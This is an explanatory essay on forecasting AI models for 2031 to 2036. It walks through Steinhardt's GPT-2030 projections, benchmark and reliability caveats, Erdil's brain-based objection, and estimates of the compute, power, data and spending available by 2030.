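# Forecasting AI models five to ten years ahead: the argument from trends, its uncertainty, and the case for early preparation

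## What is being forecast

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. Forecasts of AI five to ten years ahead concern *successor models*, which nobody has built yet and whose properties forecasters infer from how earlier models improved. Forecasters usually measure some quantity across several generations of models, work out how fast it grows, and extend the line to 2031 or 2036. The choice of quantity matters a lot because test scores, numbers of users and economic output can grow at different rates, and a forecast can easily start from one and end with a claim about another.

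### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers start with *pretraining*, in which they give the network billions or trillions of examples, much of it text, and have it predict a missing piece of each. A program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the connections to make the next prediction slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model. One measure of its quality is its *pretraining loss*, which is lower when the model is better at predicting text that was not in its training data.

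A base model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions, so developers then use *reinforcement learning*. The model produces answers, each answer is scored, and the training program shifts the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. Human raters can supply the scores, but since 2024 developers have also relied heavily on maths puzzles and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and training reinforces the chains that end in a right answer. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that this did not seem to work before 2023 because single steps were too unreliable. The chain soon went wrong, and if a model never got near a right answer, there was nothing to reinforce.

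Models that reason in this way can also use more computation while answering. When OpenAI let o1, its 2024 reasoning model, think for up to 100 times longer than normal, the model's accuracy on coding problems kept rising. This complicates forecasting a little, because the same model can do more or less depending on how much its user pays for each answer.

Finally, developers wrap the model in *scaffolding*, software that gives it a memory and tools such as a web browser or a way to run programs. The model makes a plan, the software carries out a step and returns the result, and the model revises the plan. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or gives up. A model with this scaffolding is an *agent*.

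Forecasters need a common scale for comparing models from different years. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model; the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so *effective compute* multiplies growth in training compute by growth in efficiency. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows by a factor of about 4 a year and efficiency by about 3, which makes about 12 for effective compute. The efficiency figure is the less certain of the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 a year, and over five years the difference between those rates compounds to a factor of 243.

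Compute is an input to AI models. Researchers mostly measure outputs with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a high score indicates something beyond performance on the benchmark only if the model did not train on the benchmark's data and has learned the concepts the tasks are supposed to test. The first condition has become hard to check because training data now includes so much of the internet.

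### Ability, reliability, use and effect

Suppose a user reports a bug in a large program. To fix it, someone has to find the fault among thousands of files and change a few lines without breaking anything else. The claim "AI can fix bugs" could mean four different things here, and the evidence for each is different.

*Ability* is what a model can do at its best. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for fixing bugs, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. Most are simple, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An automated grader runs tests on the model's change and passes or fails it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of them were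 broken. Some tests rejected correct fixes, and others accepted incomplete ones. Since the two percentages add up to more than 100%, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The higher score surely reflects some real improvement, but it doesn't reliably measure the share of bugs that the model can fix.

Human programmers also have to meet a higher standard than passing the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who had written what. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automated grader. They also accepted only 68% of a set of human fixes that the projects had actually adopted, and METR's estimate already adjusts for this. The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human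 programmers, could not respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap for current models may well be smaller.

*Reliability* is how dependably the model does what it can do. Take an agent that fixes a particular bug in 60% of independent attempts. Over five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or 8%. Someone who has to leave the agent running overnight cares about the 8%, even though someone showing what it is capable of would quote the 99%.

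Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, running every task five times. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The 60% agent scores 0.04 on its bug. Agents that always succeed or always fail both score 1, because the measure is meant to leave out ability. Across all their measures, reliability improved only a little over two years, while accuracy rose a lot. They tested general assistant work and customer service rather than bug fixing, with one scaffold for each, so the result may not carry over to programming.

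Small gains in reliability can matter a great deal on long tasks. If a job takes 20 steps, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about 12% of the time, while an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it about 82% of the time. 80,000 Hours uses this arithmetic to explain why agents often seem useless at some type of task and then suddenly good at it. The calculation assumes that the agent never notices and repairs its mistakes, so it probably understates how often the 90% agent would finish.

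*Use* is how many programmers hand bugs to an agent, and which bugs they hand over. Tools can come into use before they are reliable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their faults because a person reviews each change before it takes effect. Use can also lag well behind ability, for legal reasons or because people prefer to deal with other people.

*Effect* is what changes as a result, such as whether software gets better, arrives sooner or costs less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster, and one in which experienced programmers became 19% slower while believing they had sped up. METR ran the study that found a slowdown, at a time when the best agents could already complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. All these figures are for tools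 of 2025 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about the size of the effect now, but they show that we can't infer from a benchmark score even whether the tools speed programmers up or slow them down.

Even much better AI tools will probably speed up work by less than their abilities suggest, because they may speed up only part of a job. If writing code is half of an engineer's job and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% of the time it took before, a speed-up of 1.8 times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are quickly increasing their use of coding agents, but OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with that growth, because research has many other bottlenecks.

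### Two kinds of question

Forecasters predict either what AI models will be able to do in a given year, such as 2031, or the year in which AI will gain a given ability. They publish answers to both questions, usually as probabilities.

As an example of the second kind of forecast, suppose a forecaster estimates when AI will be able to fix 95% of the bugs that users report in a large program, without help and to the maintainers' satisfaction. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that this happens by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031 and 90% by the end of 2040. The *median* is the end of 2031, because the forecaster thinks the ability is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. That is not necessarily the most likely year, and the forecaster would not be surprised if it passed without the ability arriving. The period from the end of 2028 to the end of 2040 is an 80% *interval*.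 *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes 20 forecasts with 80% intervals should expect about 16 outcomes to fall inside them and four outside, so one miss shows very little. If only ten fall inside, the intervals were too narrow.

Those three numbers can also be used to answer a question of the first kind. If there is a 50% chance that the ability arrives by the end of 2031, there is a 50% chance that the best models at that time have it, as long as the field does not lose abilities it has gained. The conversion also works in the other direction. In a Forecasting Research Institute study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts saw a 50% chance that models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% accuracy by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics.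 The median arrival date is therefore 2027 for 55% accuracy and 2030 for 75%.

One thing lost in converting between scores and dates is a sense of how large an error is. In August 2025, 80,000 Hours forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, models had saturated the benchmark, leaving almost no room for higher scores. The forecast for 2026 was about 65 percentage points too low, and the forecast for 2030 was more than three years too late. Both figures measure the same mistake, and the steeper the trend, the more percentage points each year of error represents.

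An arrival date also covers only one ability and, often, only one point on the probability distribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Nobody can work out from that figure alone whether the chance by 2031 is 60% or 90%, or what the same models could do in a hospital. Their new forecast, that this will probably happen in 2027, assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. People often leave out such conditions when they restate a date as a description of future models.

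### Why five to ten years

Five to ten years from December 2026 is 2031 to 2036. METR's bug-fixing study included four models that Anthropic released between mid-2024 and September 2025, or about one every five months. At that rate, the company would release a dozen more by the end of 2031 and two dozen by the end of 2036. Training methods can also change in that time. Reinforcement learning took up a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, and according to 80,000 Hours it now takes up the majority. A forecast for 2031 therefore has to account for methods that nobody uses today, which is mostly unnecessary when forecasting the next release. The whole range also falls after 2030, beyond which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers the trajectory even harder to predict.

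Five to ten years is a short time for laws and institutions. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT was released before the Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of the Act's obligations were due to apply later.

Every extrapolation starts from what models can do now. According to 80,000 Hours, the best public models had a 50% *time horizon* of more than 16 hours by September 2026, meaning that they succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long, and in October AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Success rates were lower on real research work inside OpenAI, where agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI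 evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

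## The argument from trends, and one worked forecast of a 2030 model

In June 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, published *What will GPT-2030 look like?*. It forecasts the large language models of 2030, using the name GPT-2030 for a hypothetical successor to GPT-4 with the abilities, speed and computing resources he projected for that year. Steinhardt showed his arithmetic, and almost half of the time until 2030 has passed, so we can check his reasoning and some of the results.

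### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Steinhardt thinks people often forecast AI by taking the best current model and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. He calls this *zeroth-order forecasting*. In *first-order forecasting*, the forecaster measures how fast performance has been improving, extends that rate, and then considers what might slow it down or speed it up. The names come from calculus. If f(t) is performance today and f′(t) is its current rate of improvement, the zeroth-order estimate for h years ahead is f(t) plus an intuitive adjustment, and the first-order estimate is f(t) + h·f′(t).

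MATH, a benchmark of problems from school math competitions, is a good example. In 2022 Google's model Minerva scored 50% on it, and the best score had risen by more than 30 percentage points in a year. Another year at that rate would take the score above 80%, whereas someone going by feel might have guessed 60%. But extending the same rate to the start of 2025 gives about 125%, which is impossible, so a forecaster who uses the current rate still has to judge how progress will slow as scores approach 100%. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' predictions, expected 92%.

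Zeroth-order forecasting works fairly well for people who know what the best current model can do. Many people who were surprised by ChatGPT had never tried the similar models OpenAI already offered through a less friendly interface.

### How GPT-3's training cost becomes 1.8 million years of work

A company that can train a model has enough chips to run many copies of it afterwards. Steinhardt estimated how much work those copies could do, starting from OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3.

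Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The network produces one *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word, with one *forward pass* from input to output, and each pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The same compute used for training could therefore produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words a minute and that a word averages 1.33 tokens, which gives about 500 tokens a minute, or 2.6 × 10⁸ a year. At that rate, GPT-3's training compute is enough for about 3,400 human-years of work.

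He then projected this figure to 2030. He had two estimates for the largest training run of that year, 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP from a study of past models and 2.3 × 10²⁷ from Metaculus, and he settled on 10²⁸, which is about 33,000 times GPT-3's training compute. According to the scaling law he used, the optimal size of a model grows with the square root of its training compute. Training the 2030 model therefore takes 33,000 times more compute, but running it takes only about 180 times more. The ratio of training compute to running compute rises 180-fold, which raises the 3,400 years to about 620,000. GPT-3 was also about four times larger than the optimal size under this law, so the figure for a model of optimal size rises by another factor of four, to 2.5 million years.

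Finally, he allowed for a shortage of data. If developers ran out of good text, the ratio might rise only 8-fold, but if they made up the shortage with text written by models, it might rise 300-fold. His central guess was 100-fold, which led him to an estimate of 1.8 million human-years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. (Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and by 100 gives about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with that range.) The range covers only the middle half of his probability distribution, and he warned that it was probably too narrow.

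Each of these years is a year of thinking around the clock, which would take someone who works 2,000 hours a year more than four years. Steinhardt also expected each copy to run at five times human speed, so 1.8 million copies could finish the work in 2.4 months. Matching that pace would take about 40 million people working ordinary hours.

Steinhardt based his speed forecast partly on a test from April 2023, in which he and a colleague timed models as they counted upwards. GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute and GPT-3.5 about 1,200. Customers want faster models, but larger models run more slowly, and he saw less practical reason to go beyond about five times human speed. His range was 0.5 to 20 times human speed. If operators run fewer copies on the same chips and accept a fifth of the total work, they can also make each copy 25 times faster, raising its speed from five to 125 times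 a person's.

The estimate of 2,500 human-years of learning a day depends on copies of a model being identical, which lets developers combine what different copies learn and apply the result to all of them. A training run lasts at most about 1.2 years, so chips that can do 1.8 million human-years of work in that time can run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Steinhardt rounded this down to a million copies, which together gain a million days of experience every day. That is about 2,700 years, which he rounded to 2,500.

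| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training compute and cost per token | 3.1 × 10²³ and 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP | Calculation from the model's size and training data |
| Speed of models in 2023 | 370 to 1,200 words a minute | Measurement |
| Human thinking speed | 380 words a minute | Published measurement, but one of several he could have used |
| Tokens per word | 1.33 | OpenAI's rule of thumb; he suspected 1.5 or 2 |
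| Largest training run in 2030 | 10²⁸ FLOP | A value between two projections |
| Rise in the ratio of training cost to running cost | 100-fold | Scaling law, adjusted by judgment |
| Speed of models in 2030 | 5 times human speed | Judgment |
| Copies learning at once | 1 million | Judgment, checked against likely numbers of users |

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of human thought. The study behind that assumption estimated that people think in fragments at 380 words a minute, which would come to about 4,200 words a minute if written out as full sentences. Since models write in full sentences, the higher figure is arguably fairer, and using it would cut the estimate from 1.8 million years to about 160,000. Steinhardt preferred 380 because it is close to reading and listening speeds.

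The learning estimate has a different weakness. It measures how much text the copies process, not how much they learn from it. A person who studies for a year looks for gaps in their knowledge and works on those, but a model that learns from its users gets whatever they ask about, and a million users may ask about much the same things.

### What came early

AI models have improved at mathematics faster than Steinhardt and the forecasters he cited expected. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score as of the start of 2025. They predicted 92%, and the result was 94.8%. The difference is small, but it means about a third fewer wrong answers than predicted.

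The larger miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Steinhardt cited a median date of 2028 for an AI gold medal, but a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 of 42 points in July 2025, enough for gold. The contest's coordinators graded its answers (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Google's systems had scored 28 the year before, when experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 model worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored all 42 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei also announced a perfect score (Digital Journal, 2026, *AI catches up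 with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*).

The 2028 date, however, was a forecast for a harder event, because Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires an open-source AI. Steinhardt left out that condition, and Google's model did not meet it. The question was still unresolved in October 2025, with an estimate of August 2026. RedNote promised to release its model only after the contest.

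Steinhardt forecast that GPT-2030 would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. He proposed a test in which the model and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego, both try to prove five random theorems from a combinatorics journal, and he gave a 50% chance that the model would prove more of them than the median professor, and faster. Nobody seems to have run this test. But by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and the test uses only theorems that somebody has already proved, so models would probably pass it now. This is uncertain because developers can try many problems and announce only the successes, while the test would also count the failures.

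In competitive programming, the best system Steinhardt cited in 2023 was about as good as the median contestant on Codeforces, a contest website. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that the reasoning model o1 ranked in the 89th percentile there. In February 2025, the Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022), about the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students, was still open, and users estimated that it would happen that November. That September, Breuer (2025) announced that Gemini had reached gold-medal level at the world finals for university teams and had solved a problem that no team solved. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 informatics olympiad, under the same time and submission limits as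 the contestants. The best human scored 498.27.

So AI became superhuman at this contest about four years before 2030. However, developers had specialised the winning system for the competition, and GPT-2030 is supposed to be a general-purpose model. Steinhardt also cited a median forecast of 2027 for solving 80% of a set of competition-level coding problems. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) counts only a model's first try, whereas olympiad contestants can submit again after a failure. The question was still open in July 2025, with a median forecast of April 2027.

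These items alone are not enough evidence that the whole forecast was too cautious, because abilities that arrived early can already be counted in 2026, while any that arrive late can't be counted until 2030 has passed.

### What is on course

Steinhardt's very rough guess was that GPT-2030 would work for "several human-equivalent days" before someone had to reset or redirect it. He apparently meant working days, since he added that at five times human speed a person would have to step in every several hours. The best public models had reached a 50% time horizon of two working days by September 2026, but a model that fails at half of tasks that long still needs supervision. If progress continues at anything like its recent pace, the forecast will probably come true before 2030. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster describes predicting the year's time horizons in mid-January and realizing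 by early March that the prediction was clearly too low.

Steinhardt predicted that GPT-2030 would run machine-learning experiments by itself and write up the results, while people gave direction and judged the findings. This already describes the work at OpenAI fairly well, except that the agents there still fail about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they receive. His prediction that people would keep those roles is more likely to be wrong. Lifland and colleagues think a company will probably prefer to rely solely on AI researchers in 2027, and if they are right, Steinhardt underestimated the models of 2030.

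He also expected superhuman hacking, because models can search large programs for flaws more thoroughly than people do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters expected the best model to score 62% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, by the end of 2025, and that it reached 82%. But the exercises have known solutions, and a high score does not establish that a model is better than the best human hackers at breaking into actively defended systems.

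The forecast's compute estimate seems about right so far. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 80,000 Hours' growth rate of fourfold a year, they would reach 10²⁸ a little over three years later. At least one model reached the forecast speed early. GPT-4 Turbo generated about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after its release in November 2023, roughly six times Steinhardt's human rate, but later slowed to 1,200. Since then, developers have moved to models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so words per minute has become a worse guide to how quickly a model finishes a task.

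### What nobody can judge yet

Steinhardt gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari without help. He expected physical skills to come later than digital ones because training data is more expensive to collect and because evolution has made people very good at handling objects. The result in 2030 will be weak evidence of how well he forecasts, because neither outcome would be surprising at 40%.

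Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) includes the same model-car test. Its median date was April 2030 in February 2025 and, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, had moved to September 2032 by March 2026. These dates are not forecasts for the car test alone, because one system has to pass all of the question's tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person.

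The forecasts of 1.8 million human-years and 2,500 years of learning a day will also be hard to check, even in 2030, because they describe what a developer's chips could do if the developer used them all for one purpose. Most developers will be using many of those chips to serve customers or train the next model.

### The argument in five premises

Steinhardt's forecast is one case of a general argument, which concludes that the frontier models of 2031 to 2036 will be able to do much real work that today's models cannot. It needs five premises:

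1. The inputs to AI development, mainly computing power, data and research, keep growing.
2. More input lowers pretraining loss and raises general ability.
3. General ability predicts particular abilities, such as proving theorems or running a laboratory.
4. Test results carry over to real work.
5. No *trend break*, a lasting change in the slope of a trend, upsets the result.

If inputs grow more slowly than expected, the main effect would be to delay the predicted models. Effective compute has been growing by a factor of about 12 a year. If that fell to 3.5, developers would need ten years to get the growth they now get in five, so the models predicted for 2031 would arrive in 2036 instead. If growth stopped completely, they might never arrive.

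Inputs might instead keep growing but stop making models better. Forecasters could then predict how much the training runs of 2031 will cost, but almost nothing about what they will produce. Some critics of Steinhardt's forecast expected this in 2023. They pointed to experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, learned shortcuts that imitate multi-step reasoning instead of learning a general method, and they argued that more data and compute would not fix this. Others replied that seven years was enough time to find better methods, and results in mathematics since then support them. But if progress depends on researchers finding new methods, nobody can predict it from the growth of compute alone.

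If we could not infer particular abilities from general ability, we would still expect the models of 2031 to be better overall, but we could not say at what. Steinhardt expected GPT-2030's abilities to be uneven, superhuman at mathematics but perhaps not enough to assemble a model car. Employers and regulators usually want to know about one kind of work, so a forecast of average ability may be of little use to them.

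If test results don't carry over to practical work, the forecast covers only test scores in 2031. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once a model scores 80%, and by that standard models had already saturated nearly all the pre-2025 benchmarks in its collection. This may be partly because test questions were in the training data. The olympiad results are better evidence because the problems were new, but they don't show whether a model that wins programming contests can maintain a large program for a year.

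Trends can break in either direction, so if this premise fails, the forecast becomes less precise, but the models of 2031 are no more likely to be weak. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was arguably an upward break in the trend for mathematics. Models that speed up AI research could cause another, and one reader of Steinhardt's forecast pointed out at the time that GPT-2030's abilities would then arrive before 2030.

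If each of the five premises had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the premises are not independent and most of them can fail by degrees, which would make the conclusion later or vaguer but not false. Forecasters who plot test scores against time and leave out compute still rely on the premise that inputs will keep growing, because the scores in their charts rose while inputs were growing fast.

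### Erdil's objection

The five-premise argument starts from what AI does now and how fast it is changing. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues that this is the wrong starting point for any forecast more than a few years ahead. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But he thinks it fails for tasks AI cannot do at all, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those.

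Erdil gives several examples of forecasters who made this mistake. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne argued that computers can do only tasks for which a programmer can write out the rules, but within a decade neural networks were doing tasks for which nobody had written rules. A 2016 list of AI's important abilities omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, all of which were prominent by 2025. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction of this estimate, language models can affect 20% of tasks, automation is profitable in 23% of those, and it saves 15% of the cost. About 4.6% of tasks therefore become 17.6% more productive, which adds 0.8% to output. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is just an improved version of current language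 models, but he doesn't expect AI to stay like that for ten years.

These examples are mostly zeroth-order forecasts, and Steinhardt would reject them too. Erdil's case against first-order forecasting is narrower. When he wrote, in March 2025, AI performed very poorly at remote office work and robotics, and neither had good benchmarks. Benchmark scores tend to stay near zero and then climb quickly, so the slope during the flat part is of little use for forecasting. A straight line through those early scores might not reach the top for decades or even centuries.

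Erdil instead asks how difficult a task is in itself, using the human brain as proof that it can be done. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by age 30, so learning everything an adult knows takes about 10²⁴ operations. The brain also needs no more data than one person encounters, and Erdil infers from the size of the genome that the brain's learning algorithm is much smaller than 100 megabytes. AI developers already have enough compute and, for most tasks, enough data, but in Erdil's view they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

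Evolution found that algorithm, and Erdil calculates from the physical limits on computation that the search took at most 10⁴⁵ operations. AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. He assumes that the total they will need is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between what they have used and 10⁴⁵. If their total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives them a 16 to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves the 20% figure to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

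The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption about equal chances. The figure of 10⁴⁵ is a ceiling, and evolution may have needed far less. If the ceiling were 10³⁸ and developers had already used 10³⁰, the same method would give 37% before any halving. Erdil also gets the 1,000-fold growth by extending a trend, so his method still assumes that inputs keep growing, but it doesn't require inferring future abilities from current test scores.

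The two methods largely agree about tasks with a long record of rising scores, such as mathematics and programming, where Erdil would mostly extrapolate too. They differ on tasks where AI scores near zero. Extrapolation then gives a very distant date or none, while Erdil's method allows for sudden success within the decade. Erdil's method also suggests an order in which to expect abilities. AI should reach human level first on tasks where it has more data than a person and where evolution has not given people an especially efficient algorithm. Evolution has had far longer to improve seeing and moving than scientific reasoning. Steinhardt used much the same argument for robotics, where he had no trend to extend, so in practice he mixed the methods.

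Their predictions differ most for science. In a 2023 study of how language models would affect jobs, Eloundou and colleagues treated the need for scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist automation, because the models of the time were poor at science. Erdil instead expected science to be exposed early. The open mathematics problems that AI has solved in 2026 support him, but mathematics is an easy case for his view because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the proofs.

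## Whether computing power and other inputs can keep growing

The argument from trends starts from the premise that the inputs to AI development will keep growing. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but a training run needs chips, electricity, data and money, and a shortage of any of them could slow that growth. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated how much growth each would allow. Epoch AI followed it in September 2025 with *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. Google DeepMind trains frontier models and has an interest in the answer, but the later report's figure for the largest training run of 2030, about 10²⁹ FLOP, is lower than the earlier study's 2 × 10²⁹.

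### The limits in 2030

When the 2024 study came out, the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that figure kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ after six years, and Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training and 20 times as much as the run in Steinhardt's forecast.

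| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Basis of the 2024 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Growth forecasts for US data centres, which give one developer 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Manufacturers' expansion plans and one developer's likely share |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Stock of text, images and video on the internet |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Time that chips need to exchange results |

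To estimate the electricity needed, the researchers started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. They expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times longer. That leaves a 200-fold increase in power, to about 6 gigawatts. They expected US data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with other uses taking 60. The best-supplied developer could put about a quarter of the remaining 30 into one run, which is 8 gigawatts, only about 2 more than the run would need. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* raises the need to about 10 gigawatts and argues that runs are unlikely to get much longer, since they seem to have settled at around two months. Developers can get around part of the problem by spreading a run over several sites and by building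 their own gas or solar plants.

High-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor limited chip production. Epoch AI expected output to grow by 30 to 100% a year and a single developer to hold 10 to 40% of the world's stock of chips. In the median case, that developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time.

The study's central estimate for data starts from the roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the web. Under the usual scaling rule, a model should have one connection for every 20 tokens, or 25 trillion connections in this case. Training takes about six operations per connection per token, which makes roughly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might allow a run ten times larger, but nobody knows how much a language model learns from a second of video, and the range for data is the widest in the table. The study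 left out *synthetic data*, which models generate themselves and which has become much more useful since reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens for training its R1 model. Public human text may run out before 2030, but data as a whole probably won't, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers.

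Delays within a training run matter because each layer of a network has to wait for the one before it, and thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. The 2024 study treated this as a distant limit. In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI puts the absolute limit at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP but expects data movement to start causing problems beyond 2 × 10²⁸. If training compute grows fourfold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP, it will reach that lower threshold in just under four years, so data movement could become a constraint before 2031 unless developers find ways to process much more data in parallel.

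Money is the limit that both studies cover least. The 2024 study noted only that the cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and left open whether anyone would pay for it. The 2025 report puts the cost at about $200 billion and argues that AI companies' revenues would justify it if they kept tripling every year.

The figures in the table are mostly estimates of what developers could do if they tried. But even the lowest is 200 times 10²⁶ FLOP, a level the largest training runs have probably passed.

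### What has happened since 2024

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, after ChatGPT's success sharply increased demand for Nvidia's new H100 chip. There is some sign of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

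Although growth has fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold, it is still in the upper half of the 1.9- to 2.9-fold range that the 2024 study assumed. That range combines growth in chip output of 30 to 100% a year with new chips that are each 44% faster than the previous year's.

The largest data centres have grown faster than chip sales. The largest site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 by late May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this record doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. The record for electric power at one site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Meta plans a site with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s for January 2028. Running at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, the whole site would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁸ operations, which is more than Steinhardt expected of the largest run in 2030. The site would be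 about a third below the seven-month trend, and construction plans often slip.

Spending has kept up too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. These sums far exceed the companies' profits, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

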